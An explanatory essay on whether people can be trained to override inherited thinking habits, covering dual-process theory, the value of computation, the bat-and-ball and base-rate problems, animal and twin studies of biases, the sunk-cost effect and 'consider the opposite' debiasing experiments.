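# Can people be trained to override inherited ways of thinking? The evidence on debiasing and metacognitive training

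## What it means to override an inherited way of thinking

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a systematic error in human judgment. It developed alongside the research programme that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s, which identified many tasks on which most people depart from logic or probability theory in the same direction. Some debiasing changes the situation, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they object. The rest tries to change how people think, through warnings, lessons, practice or university courses. Much of it targets metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, because many errors happen when a person accepts a first impression that a minute's thought would have corrected.

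Some of these habits probably predate any schooling. If natural selection shaped human brains to save effort, a person who learns to stop and think is working against an evolved tendency. Experiments can test whether people can do this, and for how long.

### Two problems

Debiasing researchers use a small set of test problems. In the best known, from a 2005 paper by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

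Most people think of 10 cents, and many give that as their answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. People seem to make this mistake because they read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00", which turns the problem into an easy subtraction.

In the other problem, an event has 1,000 guests, of whom 995 are I.T. technicians and 5 are professional boxers. Someone draws one guest at random and describes that person as "strong". Is the guest more likely to be a technician or a boxer?

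"Boxer" comes to mind at once, but it is a poor guess when the group has 5 boxers and 995 technicians. Even if all 5 boxers are strong and only one technician in twenty is, there are about 50 strong technicians, ten for every boxer. "Boxer" becomes the better answer only if the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a boxer as a technician. "Strong" is too weak a clue for that, but a more telling description, such as owning a championship belt, could be enough because few technicians own one.

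### Intuition, deliberation and the rule that chooses between them

The usual account of such errors is dual-process theory. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) distinguishes two types of processing. Type 1 runs automatically once triggered and makes little demand on working memory. Type 2 uses working memory and lets a person keep a supposition separate from what they believe, as in "suppose the ball did cost 10 cents; what would the bat cost?" Type 1 is usually faster, but Evans and Stanovich don't make speed part of the definition. On their view, Type 1 processing produces a default answer, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. In an override it does, and the person replaces the intuitive answer with one reached by deliberation.

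Part of the evidence that intuition and deliberate reasoning are separate processes comes from experiments in which participants judged whether a syllogism's conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it was not, so they were often judging by belief rather than logic. In later studies, time pressure or a simultaneous memory task increased the influence of belief and reduced that of logic, which makes sense if checking the logic uses a resource that intuition does not need. Critics such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer reply that a single rule-following process could produce both sorts of answer. The case for training requires only the weaker claim that people often have a quick answer available and a slower way to reach a better one.

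Evans and Stanovich stress that Type 1 processing often gives the right answer, especially in settings whose cues a person has practised with, and that deliberation can introduce biases of its own. They class both inborn and thoroughly practised responses as Type 1, so not every Type 1 response is inherited. An inherited default is a way of responding that an agent has because of how it was built, not because it learned it in its own lifetime. The answer "10 cents" cannot be an inherited default, because nobody is born able to subtract a dollar from $1.10. People also learn their picture of boxers from the world around them. But they might inherit a readiness to accept their first answer.

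That readiness is part of a deliberation policy, the usually unconscious rule by which an agent decides when to think further, about what and for how long. A good policy can greatly reduce the computation an agent needs. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had to evaluate 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov narrowly, while Kasparov evaluated about three a second but was very good at choosing which ones. In everyday reasoning, the trigger for further thought may be much cruder. According to the three-stage model that Pennycook put forward in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, a problem can bring several intuitive answers to mind at once, and people start to deliberate if they notice that the answers conflict. If only one answer comes to mind, or they don't notice the conflict,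 nothing prompts them to think further.

### Why the policy has to come from somewhere

It is hard to settle on a deliberation policy by thinking about it, because that thinking also needs a policy. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates this with saving for retirement. Before you decide how much to save, you could decide how to decide, for example by building a spreadsheet or copying a colleague. But choosing between those methods takes thought too, so you could first decide how to choose a method, and so on. Each extra level takes more effort, and the benefit soon shrinks. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, objected that rules of thumb can also lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

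People do stop deliberating, so the chain must end in something that nobody settled by deliberating. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude that the decision system needs an inflexible core, and that slower processes can support it. They list individual learning, development, culture and genetic evolution, which is the slowest. Selection can set a policy without any thinking. Ancestors who thought for too long or too little left fewer descendants, so later generations inherited the habits of the others. A newborn then starts with some policy already in place, which experience may later adjust.

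Natural selection is in this sense an outer optimizer, a process that shapes an agent from outside by a criterion of its own. Its criterion is reproductive success, while the agent may aim to be right, to be paid or to stay healthy. Bhui and colleagues explain that such gaps can arise because a fast process inside the agent usually cannot track the slow process's criterion directly, so it tracks a proxy that can diverge from that criterion. Their example is the dopamine system, which can reinforce an addiction at the expense of both health and reproductive fitness. Surroundings also change, so a trait that suited past conditions may suit later ones badly. This shows how an agent could carry a policy that serves its own purposes poorly without having chosen it, but it doesn't establish that selection installed any particular bias, which is a separate and harder question.

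### The value of a moment's thought

To say that a policy is wrong, one needs an idea of what the right one would be. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied it in the early 1990s with the value of computation, the expected improvement in a decision from a further step of thought, minus the cost of that step. Write b for what the agent currently believes and c for the step it is considering. If the agent will act straight after that step, then

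VOC(c, b) = (expected value of the decision after c) − (expected value of deciding now, on b) − (cost of c).

In Callaway and colleagues' full version, the agent may keep thinking after c, so the gain and the cost both cover the best sequence of steps that begins with c. The agent should therefore take the step with the highest value, and when no step has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

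Suppose a person faces a problem on which intuition is right 60% of the time and thinking raises that to 90%. A right answer is worth $1, and the time and effort of thinking are worth 20 cents. An immediate answer is worth 60 cents on average, and an answer after thinking is worth 90 cents. The value of thinking is therefore 90 − 60 − 20 = 10 cents, so it is worthwhile.

If the person has instead inherited a policy that puts the cost of the same thought at 40 cents, the sum becomes 90 − 60 − 40 = −10 cents, and the person goes with intuition. Across 100 such problems they collect $60, whereas thinking each time would have brought in $90 at a cost of $20, or $70 net. Training would have to correct this sort of error, which the person has no obvious way to notice because not thinking is the right choice if a thought costs 40 cents.

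The person might also skip the thinking because they overrate their intuition, even if they price thought correctly. If a first answer feels 85% likely to be right when the true chance is 60%, the gain from thinking appears to be 90 − 85 − 20 = −15 cents. As evidence for this mechanism, Evans and Stanovich cite findings that people who feel confident in a first answer spend less time reconsidering it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

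Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. Computing the value of a whole line of thought is intractable in general, so researchers often use an approximation that treats each step as the last. This works when each step adds less than the one before, but fails when the first step is useless without later ones. Callaway and colleagues imagine an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may be too noisy to justify leaving a city alone, though two or more could be enough, so an official who looks only one step ahead never runs the first. On a simpler task, in which an agent decided how much evidence to gather before a yes-or-no prediction, a policy that looked further ahead did 20% better on average than the one-step rule. The one-step rule can stop thinking too early but not too late. *Selecting Computations* (2012) contains a proof that whenever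 the rule favors more thinking, the best policy does too.

According to the same paper, the expected number of deliberation steps under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the example, certainty would be worth 40 cents (the difference between 60% and 100%), so the limit is an average of two steps at 20 cents each, or one step at 40 cents.

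### One mistake does not make a bad policy

Thorstad argues that people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem do not necessarily have a faulty policy for deciding when to deliberate. Any such policy has to balance the risk of accepting a wrong intuition against the risk of wasting effort checking a sound one. The only way to eliminate the first risk is to check every intuition, which is not feasible. Even a good policy will therefore produce occasional mistakes on trick questions. Thorstad concludes that the answer and the reasoning that led to it are irrational, but that the higher-level control that allowed the reasoning may be perfectly rational.

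Suppose, continuing the earlier example, that intuition is right 60% of the time on deceptive problems and 90% of the time on ordinary ones, where thinking does not improve accuracy. Thinking then gains 10 cents on a deceptive problem and loses 20 cents on an ordinary one. A person who cannot tell them apart benefits on average from thinking only if more than two-thirds of the problems are deceptive. Deceptive problems are presumably less common than that in daily life, so someone with an excellent policy for daily life could do badly in a psychologist's laboratory.

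A way of thinking should therefore be judged by its results across all the cases where it is used, taking into account the time it requires. Computer scientists call this standard bounded optimality. As a contributor to Edge, an online collection of essays on science, points out, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. A course that made people deliberate over everything would raise their scores on trick questions but could leave them worse off overall. They need to think more where it helps, which means either telling deceptive problems from ordinary ones or correcting a general misjudgment of how much effort thinking is worth.

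### What an override requires

Stanovich's *Overcoming Miserly Processing* describes some of the thinking that the formula leaves out. It gives three requirements for success on problems like these. The person has to detect that the first answer needs overriding. They need the mindware, Stanovich's word for the learned rules and knowledge used to work out the better answer. And they need the mental capacity to suppress the first answer while they do the work. On the bat and ball problem, someone who never doubts "10 cents" has not detected the need to override it. Someone who doubts it but cannot set up the sum lacks mindware. Someone who starts the sum, loses track and falls back on "10 cents" could not sustain the override.

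The requirements depend on one another. A person cannot detect a conflict between their intuition and a rule they have never learned, so detection requires mindware. *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) summarises Stanovich's 2018 model, a continuum from no mindware to a thoroughly practised rule. People with a half-learned rule detect the conflict unreliably. As they learn the rule better, they notice the conflict more often and override their intuition more often. With enough practice, they apply the rule automatically, and the correct answer becomes the intuitive one.

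Burič tested part of this model on 196 adults. To measure how automatically they applied the rules, he gave them problems with no tempting wrong answer, which they had to solve within five or seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots. If the model is right, people who passed this test should also have noticed conflict more readily in deceptive problems, as shown by slower answers or lower confidence. With one exception, his measures of conflict detection showed no such link. This is evidence against the model's account of detection. It is weaker evidence against the idea that rules can become intuitive because, as Burič points out, a fully automatic rule might overpower the tempting answer so completely that no conflict remains to notice.

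Training could therefore work on detection, mindware or sustained effort, or it could replace the intuition. These changes look very different in the example. In the table, the true cost of thinking stays at 20 cents and a right answer is still worth $1.

| Agent | Intuition right | Right after thinking | Price of thinking under the policy | Thinks? | Average earnings, net of true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
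| Inherited policy | 60% | 90% | 40 cents | No | 60 cents |
| Price corrected | 60% | 90% | 20 cents | Yes | 70 cents |
| Correct price, mindware missing | 60% | 60% | 20 cents | No | 60 cents |
| Inherited policy, intuition retrained | 90% | 90% | 40 cents | No | 90 cents |

An agent without the mindware, in this case algebra, is right not to deliberate, because deliberating would cost 20 cents and wouldn't improve its answer. Once it learns the algebra, it will start to deliberate under the policy it already had. Retraining its intuition earns the most money but doesn't improve the policy, which will matter when the agent meets a different kind of deceptive problem. A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish the agent with the corrected price from the agent with the retrained intuition, because both score 90%. Researchers try to tell such cases apart with a two-response test,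 in which people give a fast answer under time pressure and mental load, then a second answer with unlimited time.

### How to tell whether a training worked

Experimenters usually report training results as an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread; g also corrects for small samples. If trained people average 70 points, untrained people average 60 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person beats 58% of untrained people at 0.2, 69% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.8.

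Burič's participants solved 3.84 of 4 base-rate problems when the description and the numbers pointed the same way, but only 1.10 of 4 when they pointed in opposite directions. He reports this as a d of 1.78, a very large effect. Participants were also less confident (d = 0.39) and slower (d = 0.20) when the two conflicted. But he tested the same people on both versions of the task, and the 1.78 matches the gap divided by the spread of the differences between each person's two scores. Divided by the ordinary spread of scores, the same gap comes to about 2.5, so effect sizes from different designs are not always comparable.

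A large effect also means little unless we know what the test contained and when people took it. Near transfer is improvement on new problems of the kind that was trained. For example, a person who has practised on the bat and ball might be told that a kettle and a mug cost $33 together, and that the kettle costs $30 more than the mug. Working out that the mug costs $1.50, not $3, is near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on problems that differ in structure, subject or setting from those trained, with no reminder of the training. The same person would show far transfer by pausing over the technicians and the boxers, or over a phone contract some weeks later. Retention is how much of a training effect remains after a delay. A group that gains 30 points on the day of training and is still 12 points above its starting score two months later has retained 40% of its gain.

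The simplest experiment teaches people to solve one kind of problem and tests them on more of the same a few minutes later. This can show that they understood the lesson, but it is weak evidence that their deliberation policy has changed, because people can do well on such a test with the old policy intact. They may have learned only to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result, which solves the bat-and-ball and kettle-and-mug problems but is useless for other kinds of problem. They also don't have to detect the error themselves, because the lesson has just told them that the obvious answer to these questions is wrong. They might now give that answer a 10% chance of being right, in which case thinking is worth 90 − 10 − 40 = 40 cents even at the inflated price. They will think hard during the test and then go back to their old habits.

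If every problem on the test is deceptive, a person who has learned when to think carefully gets the same score as a person who now labours over everything. A more revealing test would be given weeks later, without mentioning the lesson, and would mix a few deceptive problems of an unfamiliar kind with many ordinary ones. It would also record how long people spent on each problem, including the ordinary ones.

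## Which thinking defaults are inherited and why they might resist training

The origin of a bias may affect how well training works and what a success would show, although people can correct a habit without knowing where it came from. A better lesson might replace a bad rule that people picked up at school, but if a bias follows from the way brains store information, a lesson can at best teach people to work around it.

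### Neural biases and evolved preferences

*A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* (Korteling, Brouwer and Toet, 2018) argues that many biases are side effects of how all biological neural networks work. Brains evolved to move bodies, find food and detect danger. Calculation and abstract reasoning came much later and use the same networks. The paper describes four properties of these networks: they link things that occur together (association), favour information that fits their current state (compatibility), keep information even when it would sometimes be better to ignore it (retainment), and concentrate on whatever is most active while neglecting the rest (focus).

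Retainment would explain anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. People who are first asked whether the Danube is longer than 500 kilometres tend to give lower estimates of its length than people who are first asked about 5,000. They may know the first number was arbitrary, but they cannot erase it. Similarly, in hindsight bias, people who know who won an election cannot fully recover how uncertain the result looked the day before.

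Other biases, on this account, are preferences that helped hunter-gatherers survive in small groups. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) lists conformity, deference to authority, favouring one's own group, and choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later as examples. *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition* (Sacco, 2025) objects to treating such tendencies simply as errors, since they could have been useful in foraging and small-scale social life.

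Korteling and colleagues predict that people will find it easier to suppress evolved preferences than neural biases, because the preferences are less fundamental to how a brain works. Another possible reason is the value of computation, meaning how much further thought improves a decision. An extra minute of thought can help someone tempted by an immediate reward to compare it with a later one and choose the larger. Someone with an anchor in mind may gain less from that minute, because the anchor may affect which facts come to mind.

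One could also argue the opposite, that anchoring should be easier to correct than conformity or impatience. Nobody is attached to an arbitrary number, so people who learn about anchoring have no reason to resist correcting for it. But they may not want to give up their friends' approval or the pleasure of spending money today, so a person could understand a lesson about impatience and still choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

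Korteling and colleagues also put errors in statistics and probability among the more suppressible biases, because humans developed statistical skills so recently. But a person who has never learned about sample size lacks the relevant mindware, which a statistics course supplies. If their judgments then improve, they may not have suppressed any evolved tendency. Counting such courses as successes for the theory would make it too easy to confirm.

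A fair test would choose several biases of each kind in advance, such as anchoring and hindsight for one and conformity and impatience for the other. People would receive comparable amounts of training and take equally reliable tests some weeks later. If training against anchoring lasted as well as training against impatience, that would be evidence against the prediction. The experiments that Korteling and colleagues review cannot show whether the prediction is right. None of them involved training to resist immediate rewards or conformity, and the questionnaires used for anchoring were often too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

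Even a successful test would not show whether the biases are inherited. Learned habits, such as an accent, can also be hard to change, so resistance to training is poor evidence of an evolutionary origin. Researchers have looked for better evidence in other species, children, twins and societies with little market contact.

### Monkeys with money

The best-known animal experiments come from psychologist Laurie Santos's laboratory. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange small aluminium discs for food. In the main experiments, five monkeys each received 12 discs per session and spent them one at a time with either of two human traders. One trader always held out one piece of apple and the other two, but the monkey did not always receive the amount it was shown.

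| Experiment | Trader showing one piece | Trader showing two pieces | Trades with the one-piece trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives one | Gives one or two, with equal chances | 13% |
| 2 | Gives one or two, with equal chances | Gives one or two, with equal chances | 71% |
| 3 | Gives one | Gives one | 79% |

In the second experiment both traders gave one and a half pieces on average, so a monkey that cared only about how much it ate would have had no reason to prefer either. All five monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece to the one who sometimes took a piece away. They had just spent several sessions learning to favour the trader who showed two pieces, and they reversed that habit. The traders swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey had to change sides to stay with the same trader. Chen and colleagues conclude that capuchins, like people, judge an outcome against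 a reference point, in this case the amount first displayed.

They also infer loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose losing a piece has weight L and gaining one has weight G. In the second experiment, the monkeys had two reasons to choose the one-piece trader, a half chance of a gain with that trader and a half chance of a loss with the other, which add up to ½L + ½G. In the third, their only reason was to avoid a sure loss, which has weight L. Their preference was stronger in the third experiment, so L must exceed ½L + ½G, which means L exceeds G.

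This second inference is less secure. The difference between 71% and 79% was statistically significant when Chen and colleagues pooled the monkeys' data (p < 0.023), but not for any monkey alone. All the monkeys did the experiments in the same order, so by the third they had more practice at choosing the trader who showed less. Removing a piece presumably also takes a moment, and only one trader did it in the third experiment, so the monkeys might have been avoiding a slightly longer wait.

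The bias, whatever its exact nature, was mild. In the first experiment, the two-piece trader took a piece away half the time but still gave half a piece more on average than the other trader, and the monkeys chose the two-piece trader in 87% of trades.

The capuchins had lived in captivity all their lives and had never traded before, so they could not have picked up the bias from markets or from watching people invest. But they had years of experience with food that appeared and then went away, and may have learned something general from it. Humans and capuchins also may not have inherited the bias from a shared ancestor. Their lines separated some 35 to 40 million years ago, and *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of animal experiments on risk, raises the possibility that similar biases evolved separately. Rats and pigeons also make systematic errors when they gamble, but Chen and colleagues note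 that those errors do not fit the theory of gains and losses that describes the choices of people and capuchins.

Later work identified more biases that capuchins share with humans. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* attributes to them the endowment effect (asking more to give up an object than one would have paid for it) and the reflection effect (avoiding risk when an option looks like a gain and seeking it when the option looks like a loss), but reports that they did not respond to price as humans do. In *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, two monkeys gambling for tokens took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

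Chen and colleagues also describe a test of whether primates can override an impulse. An animal gets a large treat only if it reaches for a small one. New World monkeys and great apes both fail, apparently because they cannot resist reaching for the larger amount. Many primates succeed if they reach for a symbol of the treat rather than the treat itself, and Chen and colleagues' capuchins had no trouble when they paid with tokens. The impulse to reach for the larger amount is a good candidate for an inherited default, but changing the situation was enough for the animals to override it.

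### Children and small-scale societies

A bias that appears early in childhood has had less time to develop through learning. Chen and colleagues report that Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund found the endowment effect in children as young as five, with no sign that it weakened between that age and college, so years of buying and selling evidently did not remove it. But five-year-olds have already spent a long time learning about possession from siblings and parents, so the finding does not show that the effect is innate.

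Comparisons between cultures can show how much a behaviour depends on local custom. Henrich and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues also describe, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies with limited experience of markets. One player proposes how to share a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players behaved very differently across the societies, which suggests that custom strongly affects how people share. But the game measures ideas of fairness and expectations about other people, so it provides little evidence about anchoring, confirmation bias or the willingness to check a first answer. A bias found in every society could be inherited, but it could also be something that children everywhere learn, as they learn that dropped things fall.

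### What twins can show

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Most twins of both kinds grow up together, so researchers attribute any extra resemblance between identical twins to genes. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins' answers correlate at 0.25 and fraternal twins' at 0.13, heritability is 2 × (0.25 − 0.13) = 0.24, meaning that genetic differences account for 24% of the variation in answers.

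Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) applied this kind of analysis to survey answers from more than 11,000 Swedish twins in *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies*. They found moderate heritability for loss aversion, for default bias (sticking with the option already in place) and for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge, for example, that a man is more likely to play the violin and be jobless than to play the violin. Shared upbringing explained little of the variation. Pinker (2014) puts the genetic share at 20% to 30% in *Problem Solving*, a newspaper column about the research.

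Other samples have given similar or higher figures. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015) gave 1,199 Japanese twins a version of the Allais problem and found that genes explained about a third of the variation in their responses. In the classic form of the problem, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These two preferences conflict, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each.

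These figures describe how much of the difference between people is genetic, so a trait that everyone inherits can have a heritability close to zero. The number of eyes is an example, because almost everyone inherits two and most people with fewer lost one through injury or disease. Similarly, if natural selection had given everybody an equally strong tendency to prefer immediate rewards, a twin study would find no heritability for it. A high figure does not show that selection favoured the bias either. *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* gives an average of around 50% for complex psychological traits, so a figure of 20% or 30% for a decision bias is unremarkable.

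Genes may also affect a bias indirectly. Cesarini and colleagues report suggestive evidence that some of the genes behind these biases also influence cognitive reflection, which researchers measure with problems like the bat and ball. They propose that cognitive ability accounts for part of the heritable variation. Two people might be equally drawn to the more vivid description of the violinist, but one might have learned the rules of probability more easily. The difference in their scores would then be partly genetic, even though they had the same intuition. The link to cognitive reflection is also some of the closest evidence that people inherit different deliberation policies, although the test also depends on arithmetic.

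Upbringing can matter more than it appears to from the Swedish figures. In *The heritability of economic preferences*, Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023) tested adult twins with choices that affected their pay. They estimate that the shared home explains about 15% of the variation in attitudes to risk and 33% of the variation in willingness to wait for a reward. The published version, *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making*, also reports a stronger genetic influence on attitudes to risk than earlier research had found. Impatience is one of Korteling and colleagues' main examples of an evolved preference, and if families can shift it this much, training might shift it too.

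A heritable bias can also respond to experience later in life. Marginal Revolution's *The genetics of investment biases* (2014) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Henrik Cronqvist and Stephan Siegel, who compared twins to study habits such as trading too often and failing to diversify. Genetic differences explained up to 45% of the variation left after accounting for investors' observable characteristics, but work experience in finance reduced the genetic predisposition. People choose their jobs, so those who went into finance may have differed from the start. Cronqvist and Siegel note that their results are consistent with innate and evolutionarily ancient biases, though comparing twins cannot show when a bias evolved.

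### Where the sunk-cost effect comes from

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. It should not affect a decision about the future, because it is the same whatever one decides. But people often continue with a bad project because they have already invested in it. In a scenario by Arkes and Blumer, an airline has spent $10 million on an aircraft that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Many participants chose to spend the last 10% anyway.

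The classic argument that the sunk-cost effect is learned comes from a 1999 paper by Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton, which Conversable Economist's *Sunk cost fallacy do children and animals avoid it* (2014) discusses. Arkes and Ayton reviewed apparent examples in animals and found other explanations for them. For example, a bird may defend older chicks more fiercely than younger ones because older chicks are more likely to survive, regardless of the effort it has already put into them. They concluded that adults are more prone to the error than animals or young children, and suggested that adults over-apply a rule against waste. The rule makes sense for food on a plate but not for a failing aircraft project. If they are right, the sunk-cost effect comes from education, and more education might correct it.

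Reviewers disagree about whether children show the sunk cost effect. The essayist Gwern accepts that sunk costs are not a problem for animals but concludes that children do seem to show the effect. It could still come from a learned rule, since parents start telling children not to waste things very early.

The part of the argument about animals has faced more direct challenges. In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported in *Science* that mice, rats and humans all show the sunk cost effect, according to the blog Skeptophilia. They used matched tasks. In the human version, as described in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, people have 30 minutes to collect short video clips and must wait through a download delay before each one. The rodents forage for food. Both tasks test whether individuals become more willing to finish a wait the longer they have already waited.

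If one rat has waited 15 seconds of a 20-second delay and another has waited one second of a six-second delay, both have five seconds left and should be equally willing to stay. If the first rat is less likely to leave, the time it has already spent seems to affect its choice.

This comparison may be flawed because rats that do not much want the food tend to leave early. Those still waiting after 15 seconds may be hungrier or especially like the food on offer, so they could be more likely to stay even if they ignored the time they had spent. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of waiting from that of motivation, which they cannot observe directly.

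*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* reports that the time rats spent deciding whether to accept an offer did not appear to count as a sunk cost. The rats became sensitive to sunk costs only once they had decided to wait, typically after four to eight seconds in a version of the task with no separate place for deciding.

Other designs give clearer evidence that animals persist when they would do better to stop. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked a key for food. Half of the trials required 10 pecks, and the rest required 40, 80 or 160. A pigeon could peck another key at any time to start a new trial. After 10 pecks without food, continuing would take at least 30 more, while starting a new trial whenever 10 pecks failed would take about 20 on average, not counting pecks on the other key. The pigeon should therefore give up after 10,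 and the review treats the experiment as a demonstration of the sunk-cost effect. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* extends the finding to two monkey species. This counts against explanations that depend on human social life, such as a wish to stand by a public commitment. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports that mice often kept pressing a lever for a reward even after the number of presses required had become unreasonable.

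So the sunk cost effect does not require a human rule about waste, but animals can also learn it. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a preliminary study of pigeons, links the effect to a history in which more work had brought more food. A pigeon with that history has reason to expect more work to bring more food, and may carry that expectation into a setting where it no longer holds. This resembles Arkes and Ayton's explanation of the human error, except that the pigeon has no verbal rule.

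Even if animals never showed the sunk cost effect, that would not prove that people learn it. *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't. An evolutionary explanation* assumes that animals lack the effect and models how natural selection might have produced it in humans alone. In the model, sticking with a bad decision lowers a person's payoff, but it works as a kind of self-punishment and can speed up adaptation. However, the habit also slows population growth in the long run.

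The human sunk-cost effect may well have more than one source. Waiting a few more seconds for a video to download and funding a doomed aircraft could involve different processes that produce the same error. Training could help separate these processes. Researchers could teach people to ignore past costs, as some courses already try to do, and then test them on written scenarios and the download task. If they improved only on the scenarios, the lesson would have corrected a verbal rule and left an older tendency in place.

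### Errors that people have learned

The bat-and-ball error has a much clearer origin, since it depends on school subtraction. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) point out that, unlike with most other problems in the field, people have no personal stake in the answer. They will presumably accept the arithmetic that proves 10 cents wrong, but may be slower to give up a stereotype about firemen or chief executives because they believe it.

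Curing the bat-and-ball error therefore shows little about whether people can overcome evolved defaults. The lesson replaces one piece of school arithmetic with another.

Practice produces many other quick responses, and Evans and Stanovich note that Type 1 processing does not always take place in the evolutionarily older parts of the brain. An experienced doctor or chess player can recognise a situation at a glance because of years of feedback. An example from Korteling and colleagues shows how inherited mechanisms can combine with learned content. Artificial neural networks were designed to form associations, and they picked up human stereotypes from the text they were trained on. People may acquire their stereotypes in much the same way.

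Korteling and colleagues' review covered 17 training experiments with delayed tests. Many came from a programme on intelligence analysis, and the biases were chosen to suit that purpose. The biases trained most often are not those with the best evidence of an inherited origin. The table shows the number of experiments on each of these, with a few less-trained biases for comparison.

| Bias | Training experiments | Evidence that it is inherited |
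|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's view) | 10 | Theory only: the compatibility principle would produce it |
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 10 | Theory only: people may have no access to built-in mechanisms |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances) | 10 | Not established |
| Anchoring | 6 | Theory only: the retainment principle would produce it |
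| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) | 5 | Moderate heritability for the related conjunction fallacy, perhaps partly through cognitive ability; people learn the stereotypes |
| Projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 4 | Not established |
| Framing (choosing differently when the wording changes) | 1 | Related effects in capuchins and young children; moderate heritability of loss aversion |
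| Sunk-cost effect | 1 | Similar behaviour in rodents, pigeons and monkeys, but learning can also produce it |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0 | Evolutionary argument; the shared home explains about a third of the differences between people |
| Bat-and-ball error | 0 | None for the answer itself, which depends on learned subtraction |

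## One-off instructions to consider the opposite or think harder

Confirmation bias is among the biases researchers have most often tried to train away, and it was an early target of the simplest kind of debiasing, a sentence or two of instruction just before a judgment. An instruction that short cannot teach a new statistical rule or provide much practice, so if it improves people's judgments at once, they already had the ability they needed and weren't using it.

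### Judging evidence as if it had come out the other way

In 1979 the psychologist Charles Lord and his colleagues gave 48 Stanford undergraduates summaries of two studies on capital punishment, one that found it deters crime and one that found no deterrent effect. Some students supported capital punishment and the rest opposed it. On average, each side thought the study it agreed with was better research and ended up more committed to its original view. *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment* (Frenkel and Stark, 2016) calls this assimilation bias, the tendency to interpret mixed evidence as support for what one already believes.

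Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether instructions could reduce this polarisation. They again gave participants two conflicting studies, this time in three groups, each with 20 supporters and 20 opponents of capital punishment. The first group received no special instructions, and its members' attitudes moved further apart, as in 1979. The experimenters asked the second group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", but its members polarised just as much. They told the third group to ask themselves at each step "whether you would have made the same high or low evaluation" if the study had found the opposite, and this group polarised significantly less than the other two.

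When people follow the prompt psychologists call "consider the opposite", they ask themselves how they would judge something, or what would be true, if the opposite view were correct.

The request for objectivity probably failed because the students already believed they were objective. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment reads that murder rates were no lower in states with the death penalty than in neighbouring states without it. She may sincerely object that neighbouring states differ in many ways. Trying to be fair won't stop her, because the objection is reasonable. But if she imagines the same comparison with the opposite result, she may realise that she would have accepted it. The method is the same, so only the conclusion can explain why she judges the two differently.

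The second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They tend to look for evidence that fits. For example, someone who has heard that a new colleague is outgoing might ask what he enjoys about parties, and even a shy colleague could think of something. The experimenters gave explicit instructions to consider the opposite, and also tried materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, which had 150 participants in total, considering the opposite reduced bias more than a request to be fair and unbiased did. Lord and colleagues proposed the strategy as a way to retrain social judgment, but they measured only how people judged with the help of the prompt, so they could not tell whether anyone's habits had changed.

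The effect does not always replicate. According to Frenkel and Stark, Daniel Laughlin repeated the experiment for a dissertation in 2001 and found that the prompt significantly affected views about technology in education. Its effects on views about capital punishment, the original topic, were not statistically significant.

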